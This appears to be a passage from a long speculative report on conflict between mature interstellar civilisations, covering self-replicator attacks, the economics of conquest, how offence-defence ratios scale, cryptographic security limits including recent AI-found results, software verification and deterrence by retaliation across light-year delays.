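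In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas (2000) estimated that a basic self-replicating machine would need at least 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. He calculated that one such machine and its descendants, with nothing to slow them down, could consume all life on Earth in a little over two hours.

Waste heat would slow an attack by replicators. Any use of energy produces it, as *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) stresses. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) proposes looking for alien civilisations by their waste heat, because this requires few assumptions about how they behave. Freitas supposed that replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. If they completed their last doubling in less than about 12 days, the Earth's surface would get hotter than boiling water, and they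 would ruin the living matter they fed on. To keep the warming to 4°C, which he took to be near the limit of what climate monitoring could detect, they would need about 20 months. Freitas concluded that a watchful defender could find them in time.

Freitas's limits are much weaker for a mature attacker. Drexler had suggested that very efficient machines might need to give off only 0.1 megajoules of heat per kilogram, which by Freitas's table would cut the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, but one might well exist at technological maturity. Peter McCluskey also objected that an attacker can kill living things without converting them, and that such an attack might spread about ten times faster than the heat analysis suggests.

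Freitas considered attackers that multiply quietly before they start to destroy. In his account, the defender has three advantages during the quiet phase. It can build its own machines in advance and put them where they will be needed, those machines do not have to copy themselves while they fight, and wrecking a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the destruction starts, only advance preparation remains fully effective.

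Far from a star, a shortage of energy limits replicators more than heat does. A comet 10 km wide and 50 AU from the Sun receives about 43 megawatts of sunlight. If building each kilogram takes 100 megajoules, machines powered by that light would need 74,000 years to build a billion tonnes of themselves. At Drexler's lower figure, they would need 74 years. In both cases, the comet would give off no more heat than before they arrived. To finish in ten years at the higher figure, they would need another energy source, such as fusion, and the comet would radiate about 7,000 times its natural heat.

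A search for heat therefore finds fast replicators but may miss slow ones, which the defender can find by inspecting the comets directly. The Sun has perhaps a trillion comets, and one-kilogram sensors for all of them would together weigh as much as a single comet about 1.5 km wide. Freitas estimated that inspecting every cell on Earth, apart from bacteria, once a year would take only about 1,000 cubic metres of tiny machines running on 10 gigawatts. Replicators are thus a serious threat until a power has its sensors in place, and probably a much smaller one afterwards.

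### Conquest as a long investment

An attack can use enormous resources and still be worth making. Shulman told Patel that a star holds a huge amount of energy but releases it over billions of years. If an attack uses a thousand years of a star's output and the attacker then holds the captured star for a billion years, the attacker gains a million times the energy it used. Leaving retaliation and bargaining aside, the attack is worth making if its chance of success is better than one in a million.

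This weakens the earlier estimate that, at a ratio of 30 to one, a defender could make conquest unprofitable by putting 4% of everything it owned into defence. A defender that lives on starlight can only use the energy its star has released so far. If it puts 4% of its output into defence for a thousand years, it accumulates 40 years' worth of output. An attacker would then need 1,200 years' worth to capture nearly a billion years' worth. Even if defences never wore out, the defender would need about 450 million years at that rate to make conquest unprofitable.

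A rival with one star would need more than a thousand years to collect enough energy for this attack, but a rival with a million stars would need less than half a day.

The same reasoning applies to war between galaxies. According to Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, such a war would last millions of years. An attacker that put its galaxy's entire output into the war for a million years would have used only a thousandth of what it could get from capturing an equal galaxy and holding it for the next billion years. The paper's conclusion that the war would not be worthwhile therefore depends mostly on the attack being very unlikely to succeed.

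Shulman's argument requires a patient attacker. One that discounts future gains by 0.1% a year values a billion years of output at only about a thousand years' worth, so its gain would only just match the resources it used in the attack. The attacker also has to keep control of the star for all that time, and the forces it sends may develop aims of their own. The attacker would presumably settle any unclaimed stars first, so it would be most tempted to conquer once none were left.

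### Destroying the prize

Shulman also gave Patel a counter-argument. If a defender can put its stars into black holes and extract most of the usable energy before the attacker takes over, it can spend that energy on fighting. The attacker then uses a lot of resources to gain very little.

For this to work, the defender has to be quick, but black holes consume matter slowly. Light from the hot disc around a black hole pushes back on the matter falling in, which limits how fast the hole can grow while still releasing energy efficiently. At that limit, a black hole of ten solar masses would take about 18 million years to consume one Sun, whereas the defender would have only about a year's warning of a projectile from a neighbouring star. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, which is about four million times as heavy as the Sun, could consume the same mass in roughly 45 years, but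 the defender would have to move its star there first.

A defender that only wants to spoil its star can work faster, because it does not have to collect the energy, but it has to spoil almost all of the star's supply. In Shulman's example, an attacker with an even chance of success still expects to gain if the star has more than 2,000 years of output left, so the defender would have to destroy 99.9998% of a billion-year supply. Even if the star is inside a black hole, a conqueror may be able to recover some energy, since up to 29% of a spinning black hole's mass is rotational energy that can in principle be extracted.

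Destroying part of the prize helps the defender much more when the attack itself would use up a lot of resources. If conquest would use up resources equal to 40% of the prize, and again has a one-half chance of success, the attacker has nothing to gain once the defender can destroy 20% of the prize.

An attacker also has to believe that the defender would carry out its threat to destroy the resources. If the invaders mean to kill the defender anyway, it loses nothing by destroying what they came for, so the threat is believable. An attacker can make the threat less believable by offering terms. If a defender that has lost the war could keep a tenth of its star by surrendering, it would be better off accepting. To keep the threat believable, the defender might have to build machinery that it could not switch off, and such machinery could go off by mistake. A threat to spend the energy on weapons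 is believable without such machinery, because a defender under attack would want to do that anyway. Cryptographic locks on the resources, if they hold, might avoid the need to destroy anything.

Some attackers would not mind if the resources they were fighting over were destroyed. Sandberg imagines a civilisation that wants above all to prevent suffering and has a neighbour whose use of its resources causes pain. The first civilisation might attack only to deprive the neighbour of those resources, so it would also achieve its aim if the neighbour burned its own stars.

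### What happens as both sides arm

This report has so far assumed a fixed ratio of attack to defence spending, such as 30. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that this ratio can change as both sides spend more.

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of many points along a front. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker needs a local advantage to break through, and only so many troops can usefully crowd into one point. Their missile example is simpler. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is

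QA(1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor stops its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits if nothing stops it.

In the table, both sides have equal forces. The invasion has 100 possible points of attack, one unit of force fills a point, and the attacker needs a two-to-one advantage to break through. For the missiles, P is 0.9 and Q is 1.

| Force on each side | Troops that break through | Missiles that hit |
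|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 20 | 12 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

In the invasion, larger armies help the attacker at first, because it can concentrate on gaps in the defender's line. As the armies grow further, they help the defender, which can then fill the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software flaws. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker will on average have nine that the defender has missed. That average rises to 25 if each side finds 50, and falls back to nine if each finds 90.

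Missile defence may never reach this turning point. Each interceptor can miss, and interceptors would get in each other's way if a defender tried to fill the sky with them. The pattern appears if full coverage of a point stops nearly every attack there and the defender has the resources to provide it everywhere.

Laser stations in space are somewhere in between. They don't collide with each other, and each can fire at many projectiles in turn. But since a single habitat needs at least half a million of them, a defender could at first fully cover only a few valuable sites, and billions of scattered habitats would have gaps in their defenses for much longer.

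Garfinkel and Dafoe name three ways technological progress can shift the balance: it can create a new form of conflict, change how an existing one works, or increase how much each side invests. Maturity ends the first two. The third can continue as long as the powers keep building, so the advantage could pass from defender to attacker, or back, without any new invention.

### Large attackers and coalitions

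The two models differ on whether a small power can hold out against a large one. In the invasion example, a defender with 50 units is safe from an attacker of any size, because only a limited number of troops can fit at each point. In the missile example, 100 missiles fired against 100 interceptors score 10 hits. If the attacker fires ten times as many, at least 900 meet no interceptor and about 910 hit, which is 91 times as many hits.

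Nothing obvious limits how many projectiles can converge on one region of space, so the missile model is probably the better model of a war between stars. This counts against the strong claim that prepared powers of every size are safe.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* makes a related criticism of Millidge, arguing that assuming two equal powers makes the result circular and that inequality is the normal case. Within one star system the inequality could be extreme. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the Sun has 99.8% of the Solar System's mass and all of its energy. Whoever owned a swarm around it would have about two billion times as much sunlight as falls on the Earth. The essay suggests that a huge advantage in intelligence on Earth might still win, but two mature rivals would be unlikely to differ so much.

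Several small powers can also act together as a large one. Suppose ten powers each own 100 units of resources, and nine of them attack the tenth. If they are certain to win and the war uses up 40 units, they gain 60 in total, or a little under seven each. But each attacker has then helped remove a possible ally and has to worry about being the next victim. A power that thinks ahead might stay out or take the victim's side.

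Wiblin mentions that a long war would be visible across the universe and could draw in third parties, but their help may come too late. An ally ten light years away would learn of an attack ten years after it began, and its ships would need more than another ten years to arrive. It could perhaps recapture the victim's star or punish the attacker, but it could not stop the initial attack.

### More than one balance

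Some critics doubt that there is a single offence-defence balance. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, respond to complaints that the idea has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offence-defence balance for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents.

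Millidge thinks an attacker is extremely unlikely to wipe out a prepared galaxy but might cripple one it took by surprise. In a standoff, a power that only wanted to slow its rival's growth would have much better odds than one that wanted to conquer it.

Each pair of rivals also has two balances between attack and defence, one for each direction of attack. The Course Correct, a blog, illustrates this with two invented countries, here called A and B. A would have to spend three times as much to invade B as B would need to spend on defence. B could invade A for a sixth of what A would need to spend on defence. Multiplying the two ratios, 3:1 and 1:6, gives 1:2, which favours attack. Both countries then have a reason to strike first, even though B is well defended.

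The first country then builds walls that improve its ratio as a defender from 1:6 to 1:1, and the combined figure becomes 3:1 in favour of defence. But a third country has biological weapons that it has never used, because it was afraid the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls keep the disease inside the first country, so the third country can now attack. The same could happen in space if one power's shield against replicators also stopped them from drifting back to whoever had released them.

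## What cryptography can and cannot protect

Distance gives no protection against attacks through computers. A hostile program weighs nothing and travels at the speed of light, so the cost term K is almost zero. If K is zero and the other terms in the earlier example of the attack condition stay the same, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 0.2. Millidge's scenario doesn't include hacking, so a defender that could survive every laser and projectile attack in it might still lose its galaxy to a rival that took control of its machines.

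Cryptography is the standard example of a defence that greater intelligence may not overcome. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Intelligence helps an attacker find shortcuts, but if a cipher has none, even a superintelligent agent can only guess keys, and physics limits how many guesses it can make.

### Secrecy that no computation can break

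Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that no computer, however powerful, can break a cipher called the one-time pad. Its key, the pad, is a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back. With the pad 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. But each of the 16 possible four-bit messages has some pad that turns it into 1101. For the message 0000, that pad is 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 therefore learns nothing except the message's length.

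It is hard to supply enough one-time pad, because reusing any of it leaks information. This would be less of a problem for a mature civilisation than it is today. If a memory stored one bit for every thousand carbon atoms, a kilogram of it would hold 5 × 10^22 bits. A settler ship carrying that kilogram could exchange a billion bits a second with home for about 1.6 million years before the pad ran out.

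Both sides need copies of a one-time pad before they can use it, so two civilisations that have never met cannot talk this way. Anyone who secretly copies the pad can read everything. The pad also does not stop tampering, since an attacker who guesses the wording of a message can alter it by flipping chosen bits. The sender can guard against this by using a little more shared key to add a check that an attacker has almost no chance of forging.

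### The energy needed to guess a key

Most encryption uses a short key, typically 128 or 256 bits, to protect any amount of data. An attacker can then try every key until one produces a sensible message. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space today, this is 2.9 × 10^-23 joules. The table assumes that the attacker erases just one bit for each key, although really testing a key takes thousands of operations. The last column uses the 10^35 watts that Millidge gives a galaxy-scale attacker.

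| Key length | Least energy to count through every key | Time at 10^35 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10^16 joules | far less than a nanosecond |
| 192 bits | 1.8 × 10^35 joules | 2 seconds |
| 256 bits | 3.3 × 10^54 joules | 1 trillion years |

A large hydrogen bomb releases about 10^16 joules, while getting 3.3 × 10^54 joules would mean converting about 19 million Suns entirely into energy. Doubling the key length hardly affects the defender. By contrast, in the earlier example of projectiles and laser stations, the best ratio of attack to defence spending was a few hundred thousand to one.

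These figures apply only to computers that erase information as they run, since Landauer's principle limits only the energy needed for erasure. A reversible computer, which can run each of its steps backwards, does not have to erase anything as it goes. In principle, it could work through the keys using arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough.

Quantum mechanics also limits speed, to about 5 × 10^50 steps a second for each kilogram of computer. A machine with the mass of the Earth running at that limit could try every 256-bit key in about 36 seconds. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but we cannot conclude from the energy calculation alone that 256-bit keys will always be safe. A computer made from all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, running at the same limit, would need about 5 × 10^42 years to try every 512-bit key.

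Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps, so a 256-bit key is roughly as strong against it as a 128-bit key is against ordinary guessing. The saving is smaller in practice because the steps must run in sequence, and splitting the search among M machines makes it only √M times faster. If each machine tried a billion steps a second, finishing within 1,000 years would take about 7 × 10^37 machines. At one gram each, they would weigh as much as 36,000 Suns, which is far more than the mass of a single star system but available to a galaxy-scale civilisation. Doubling the key length to 512 bits would cancel the algorithm's whole advantage.

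An attacker could also wait for the universe to cool. Over more than a trillion years, empty space should cool to around 10^-30 kelvin, and erasing a bit would then take about 10^30 times less energy. Making the key a hundred bits longer would offset the attacker's gain.

### Secrecy that rests on unproved hardness

A defender can always choose a key too long to guess, but it cannot prove that guessing is the attacker's best method. *P vs. NP for Dummies*, by Aaronson, gives one informal version of the P versus NP problem as whether brute-force search is ever essentially the best algorithm possible. If P equalled NP and someone found a fast general method, an attacker could find a short key almost as easily as its owner could check it. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not establish that a cipher is secure, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, and a cipher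 needs nearly every key to be hard to find.

Public-key cryptography depends most heavily on unproven assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are. It lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key while others listen. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that cryptographers can often prove that an efficient attack on a scheme would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but that how hard the problem is is still unknown.

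In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an influential guess about how hard such problems can be. It held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the task of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. By August 2026, the best general method took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*.

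It is false, as Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof in late October 2026, which their AI models had found, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler one a month later. The time needed for 3-SAT grows more slowly than any exponential. It may still grow faster than any fixed power of n, so P versus NP remains open, a point that Popular AI (2026) also makes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

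The new methods do not help anyone guess a key. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only for problems with more than 10^10,000 variables. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so not even a galaxy-scale civilisation could write such a problem down.

3-SAT methods in general are also poorly suited to attacking ciphers. To turn the search for a 256-bit key into a 3-SAT problem, an attacker has to add a variable for each intermediate step of the cipher. If this comes to 10,000 variables, the older 1.307^n method would take about 2^3,863 steps, far more than the 2^256 needed to try every key.

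### What the refutation led to

The refutation has already led to theoretical attacks on one kind of public-key cryptography. Elliptic-curve schemes rely on the discrete logarithm problem, in which someone repeats a mathematical step a secret number of times and an attacker who sees only the start and the end has to find that number. For P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, the best general attack takes about 2^128 operations.

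According to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum built on the refutation to find an algorithm with an expected running time of

2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4))

where b is the number of bits. The O hides an unknown constant, so the formula gives no actual cost for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key this way. If the constant were one and the logarithm were to base 2, the exponent for 256 bits would be about 152, which is worse for the attacker than the old 128. The new method would start to win only above 65,536 bits.

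A later paper described a version that uses no random choices, and social media posts claimed that elliptic-curve signatures had been broken. Satoru Kanno (菅野 哲), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through the paper's procedure for P-256 and found that one step alone would take far more computation than the old attack. Kanno saw no reason to lower the estimate of P-256's strength, but did not rule out faster variants.

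Another set of findings is still secret. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, US agencies had said that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

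Neither statement named the affected systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the algorithms listed in the US National Security Agency's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already preferred the same alternatives. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays the security specialist Bruce Schneier's report that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

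What happens to these curves hardly matters for a standoff between mature powers, because a mature attacker would presumably have a large quantum computer, which could break them quickly with Shor's algorithm. The schemes that might survive are the post-quantum ones, which are designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says it remains confident in its own post-quantum standards.

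Some of those standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on one family of lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack needs far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) also says that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography.

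But the attack could matter more to a civilisation that plans to scale its keys up against a galaxy-sized enemy. As CIRG explains, the security of these schemes would increase much more slowly with size than cryptographers had believed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an attack on a problem of size n takes n^(log₂ n) steps. At n = 1,000, this is about 2^99 steps. To square the attacker's work, the defender would have to make the problem about 17 times as large. If the work grew exponentially, doubling the size would be enough. Enlarging the problem would still add more work for the attacker than for the defender, but not by the enormous margins in the table above.

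Anthropic found no such attack on lattices without the extra structure, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. Schemes based on these lattices would be a better choice for a civilisation that could tolerate their lower efficiency.

### Trusting a cipher for a million years

People trust a cipher because many capable attackers have failed to break it. ETH stood for 27 years before AI refuted it, so human mathematicians' failure to break a cipher is weak evidence that superintelligent agents would fail too. Failure by such agents would be much stronger evidence at technological maturity, when they might have studied the cipher for thousands of years. Even then, a rival could keep a successful attack secret. Soghoian asks whether the National Security Agency already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies found, and outsiders cannot tell.

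*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. Changing algorithms is much harder for a civilisation spread across a galaxy. News of a broken cipher would take up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and so would any instruction to replace it. If the break let an attacker forge signatures, it could also send false instructions. The dispersal that protects a defender from lasers therefore makes its cryptography slower to repair.

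The defender can prepare by using several schemes at once, so that an attacker has to break all of them. CIRG recommends such combinations today. If each of three schemes had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a thousand. But a single mathematical discovery might break several at once, so the most important links should probably use one-time pads.

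Changing ciphers also doesn't protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. Valsorda repeats the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now, hoping to read it later.

### Proving that software is correct

An attacker does not need to break a cipher if it can exploit a mistake in the program that runs it. There is an argument that defenders must eventually win, because a program of fixed length has a finite number of flaws and a defender that keeps repairing them will fix them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of software flaws fits this argument, since once each side has found every flaw, the attacker knows of none that the defender has missed.

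Repairs can introduce new flaws, and searching never shows that none remain. A programmer can show this by writing down exactly what the program should do, then proving mathematically that it does this for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, for which researchers completed such a proof in 2009. The code had about 8,700 lines, while the proof had around 200,000 and took some 20 person-years.

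AI should make it much easier to prove that software is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic released their refutations of ETH with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Proofs about software tend to be long and tedious rather than deep, so systems that can prove advanced mathematics can probably learn to write them. AI systems also found and patched flaws in widely used open-source programs during the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US research agency DARPA concluded in 2025.

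No method can decide for every program whether it is correct. A defender can avoid this problem by writing each program together with a proof that it is correct, and running only programs that have such a proof. A valid proof has no exceptions, so even a superintelligent attacker could not find one.

The argument therefore applies well to mature powers that have had time to rebuild their software. It is weaker for the years before that, when attackers may find flaws faster than defenders can replace old systems. Even after speeding up their plans, Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to the new cryptography until the first half of 2027.

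### What lies outside the proof

A proof covers only the statement as written. Popular AI notes that people still have to check what a machine-checked proof formally states. For example, the discrete-logarithm paper says that Lean verified all of its theorems, but Kanno could not find public proofs that supported so broad a claim. A program can also meet a specification that is itself wrong. The specification might let any officer with a valid signature shut down the defences because nobody considered that an officer could be a traitor.

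The proof also assumes an ideal computer. Real chips overheat, suffer radiation damage and sometimes contain deliberate faults. They also leak information. If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of the key is 1, an attacker who times it often enough can work out the key, even though all the program's answers are correct. Power use and stray radio waves can also reveal keys. Most such leaks are detectable only from nearby, so they would mainly help an attacker that had already hidden small machines inside the defender's territory. The sensors used to detect replicators would therefore also protect the defender's secrets.

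Supply chains are a larger problem for a civilisation whose factories build other factories. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler, the program that turns written code into machine instructions, could insert a backdoor into other programs and into every later version of itself, without leaving any trace in the source code. A similar fault in the first machines to settle a galaxy could end up in all their descendants. Billions of scattered habitats would then share one weakness, and a single broadcast might disable them all. Independent designs would reduce this risk, but each would need its own proofs and inspections.

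Persuasion is harder to rule out. Cryptography can verify who sent a message, but it cannot stop the recipient from believing a lie. The defender's most valuable software may be the minds that make its decisions, and nobody knows how to specify a mind that is open to good arguments but immune to manipulation. A defender could refuse to read anything from its rivals, or accept only short messages in a fixed format, but it would then lose some of the gains from bargaining, which lowers B and makes war relatively more attractive.

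Encryption can conceal the locations of habitats and retaliatory forces. Related methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, may also let rivals check facts about each other without seeing everything. But cryptography cannot stop a relativistic projectile, and an invader that captures a habitat can dismantle it without any passwords.

### Resources locked by keys

If a defender could lock its matter and energy so that only a key-holder could use them, the value of conquest, V, would collapse without the defender having to destroy anything. The simplest version is machinery that executes only signed commands. A conqueror could not run this machinery but could melt it down, and self-copying machines would soon build replacements.

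Physics allows energy itself to be locked with a key, through Landauer's principle in reverse. Letting a bit with a known value become random can draw up to kT ln 2 of useful work from the surrounding heat. An owner can fill a memory with bits that look random but can be regenerated from a short key, then use the key to turn them back into zeros and use those as fuel. A thief without the key gains nothing, because reading the bits into a second, blank memory uses up as many zeros there as it would recover in the first.

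This locks up very little energy. With one bit per carbon atom at room temperature, a kilogram of memory would hold about 140,000 joules. A thief could ignore the bits and drop the kilogram into a rapidly spinning black hole, releasing 3.6 × 10^16 joules at 40% efficiency, about 250 billion times as much. No known lock protects the energy in matter from someone who physically controls the matter.

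A defender can, however, encrypt its records, discoveries and stored copies of its minds, so that a conqueror without the keys would get only the material they were stored on. Suppose such information made up 30 of the 100 that the attacker hoped to seize in the earlier example. Encrypting it would reduce V to 70, and the left side of the attack condition would fall from 30 to 12. That is slightly more than the 10 available from bargaining, so attacking would remain the better option. Encryption would probably reduce V by less between mature powers, because both already know nearly every useful design.

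Encrypting stored minds also prevents a conqueror from running them as hostages, unless it captures the keys. The defender can split each key into shares held by ten habitats, so that any six shares can rebuild the key and any five reveal nothing about it. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979, and like the one-time pad, it remains secure against unlimited computing power. But if the habitats are light years apart, the defender has to wait years to open its own archive.

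## Deterrence by retaliation over long distances and delays

A power that cannot keep an attacker out can still rely on deterrence by punishment. Strategists call it mutual assured destruction when two sides can each ruin the other even after absorbing a first attack. Deterrence by punishment works only if some of the victim's forces survive, detect the attack, identify the attacker, can reach it and are willing to strike back. The attacker must also believe beforehand that they would be willing. If survival, detection, identification, reach and will each have an independent 0.9 chance, then q, the chance of effective retaliation in the attack condition, is only 0.59.

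### The first-strike threshold

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

where I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival (a probability here, not 3.14). This is a simple case of the attack condition. Either the strike disarms the rival or retaliation follows for certain, and staying at peace brings neither gain nor loss.

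The table sets I at 1.

| Chance of disarming the rival (π) | V* if D is 100 | V* if D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 202 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 1,810 |

Doubling the threatened damage at most doubles the threshold, while cutting π from 0.9 to 0.5 raises it more than eightfold. To raise the threshold that much through destructive power alone, the defender would have to threaten about nine times as much damage, and the attacker may not own enough to lose that much.

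Hidden and dispersed forces therefore matter more than large ones. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding and destroying any one hidden fleet. If the defender has 22 fleets in unrelated places, the attacker has only about a 0.1 chance of destroying them all, and the threshold rises from 12 to more than 900. This calculation requires the places to be unrelated, since one stolen list of locations could expose every fleet.

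This calculation also assumes that any single surviving fleet could do the full 100 of damage. If the defender instead divided one fleet into 22 parts, it would be much more likely to inflict some damage, but the average amount would not change. Whether a little damage is enough to deter the attacker depends on how much the attacker will tolerate. In *MAD with aliens?*, Korhonen (2013) cites a study that treated the ability to destroy ten cities as enough for deterrence between the United States and Russia. Even the ten largest American cities held only about 8% of the country's population. Korhonen suggests that threatening between 1% and 10% of everything the attacker has might be enough, though this is a guess based on the behaviour of a few human governments.

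A small group of survivors can also grow before it strikes back, because retaliation has no deadline. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 survivors growing by 1% a year could repopulate the Earth with seven billion people in just over 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short compared with how long an attacker would hope to keep its gains. Self-copying machines would need far less time to recover their numbers.

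### What an attacker has to get right

Korhonen lists four conditions for an attacker to go unpunished. The attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and there must be no other civilisation nearby that is willing and able to attack it in turn. If the attacker is 95% sure of each condition, its risk of punishment is still 18.5%, and at 90% the risk is 34%. To reduce the risk to 1%, it would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

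The percentages are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes the four conditions are independent. But old information makes all four harder to meet. According to Korhonen, even if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attack at close to the speed of light would then arrive at least 400 years after the events the attacker based its plan on.

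Korhonen worried that the victim might invent new weapons in those 400 years. A mature victim would have nothing left to invent, but it could still move its forces, build more, or send some to other stars.

### Striking an enemy that is ready

The physics that protects a defender also protects an attacker from retaliation. Wiblin's paranoid galaxy keeps hidden forces for what Wiblin calls a devastating counter-bombardment, but it would mostly hit empty space if the attacker has scattered its habitats too.

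At the illustrative ratio, where an attacker must outspend a defender 30 to one, an aggressor that put 4% of its resources into defence could be overwhelmed only by an enemy that spent 120% of the aggressor's total resources. Survivors of a first strike would have far less than that. They could still concentrate their attacks on a few places, or on anything that has to stay near a star, so they might do real damage even though they could not win.

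Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial are partly substitutes. Where defence is very strong, retaliation can do little harm, but the first strike would probably fail anyway. Retaliation is most useful between powers that can hurt each other badly and cannot find each other's weapons. Powers at neighbouring stars may fit this description better than powers in neighbouring galaxies, because the defender's advantage is smaller between stars.

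An aggressor also knows the earliest date retaliation could arrive. If a power in Andromeda fires lasers at the Milky Way, it has five million years to move whatever it can before return fire arrives.

But the conqueror has to stay dispersed for as long as it suspects that anyone survived. In the earlier example, 30 of V's 130 came from no longer having to stay dispersed. The conqueror can't gain that 30 while there might be hidden survivors, so V falls to 100 even if they never attack.

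### Punishment that arrives millions of years late

Delay weakens a threat of retaliation less than it might seem, because the attacker's gains are delayed too. Few people would give up an immediate prize to prevent a loss in five million years, but ships travelling at 0.9c would take 2.8 million years to reach the conquered galaxy. The first possible punishment would therefore come only about 2.2 million years after the first gains.

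If the aggressor discounts the future by one part in ten million each year, it would give the punishment about 80% of its full weight relative to the prize. If it discounted ten times as fast, that weight would fall to 11%, but the prize itself would be worth only 6% of its full value to the aggressor when the war began. Because the aggressor has to commit resources to the war at the start, impatience weakens its incentive to attack as well as the threat of punishment.

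Between stars ten light years apart, delay hardly matters. A projectile at 0.9c crosses in 11 years and the reply takes another 11.

Over long delays, changes in the agents weaken deterrence more than impatience does. After five million years, the minds that ordered the attack may have died, merged or adopted different goals, so retaliation would fall on successors who had no part in it. The threat of retaliation does little to deter an aggressor that cares little about its successors. The victim's survivors may also doubt that revenge would achieve anything.

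They might still have a practical reason to strike. Korhonen argues that the more severe an attack is, the more likely its survivors are to conclude that they must destroy the attacker to be safe, although trying would draw its attention to them again. This reason weakens as the original aggressor changes into something else.

### Knowing whom to blame

*Colder Wars* argues that rocks used as weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, carry no evidence of who launched them. Satellites can track a missile back to its launch site, and the mix of isotopes in the fallout can show which country made a bomb. But an attacker could push comets inwards from the edge of the victim's own planetary system, and the fragments would show only that they were local. It could also throw a comet from a second power's system at a third power, which might then retaliate against the wrong party.

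This objection to threats of retaliation is serious for slow attacks but weaker for fast ones. A projectile at 0.9c needs a sideways speed of about 4,700 km/s to change its direction by one degree, so it travels in nearly a straight line. If a victim near the Sun can trace the path to within one degree, only one or two stars in the first 100 light years will be close to that line. The victim can then work out where the projectile came from, but not who launched it, because an attacker could send a launcher to an empty system or hide one in a neighbour's territory.

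The sensors that a prepared power would put on its comets to detect replicators would also detect thieves. The victim of an attack might still suspect that power, because the signature on its sensor records proves only that it issued them, not that they are accurate.

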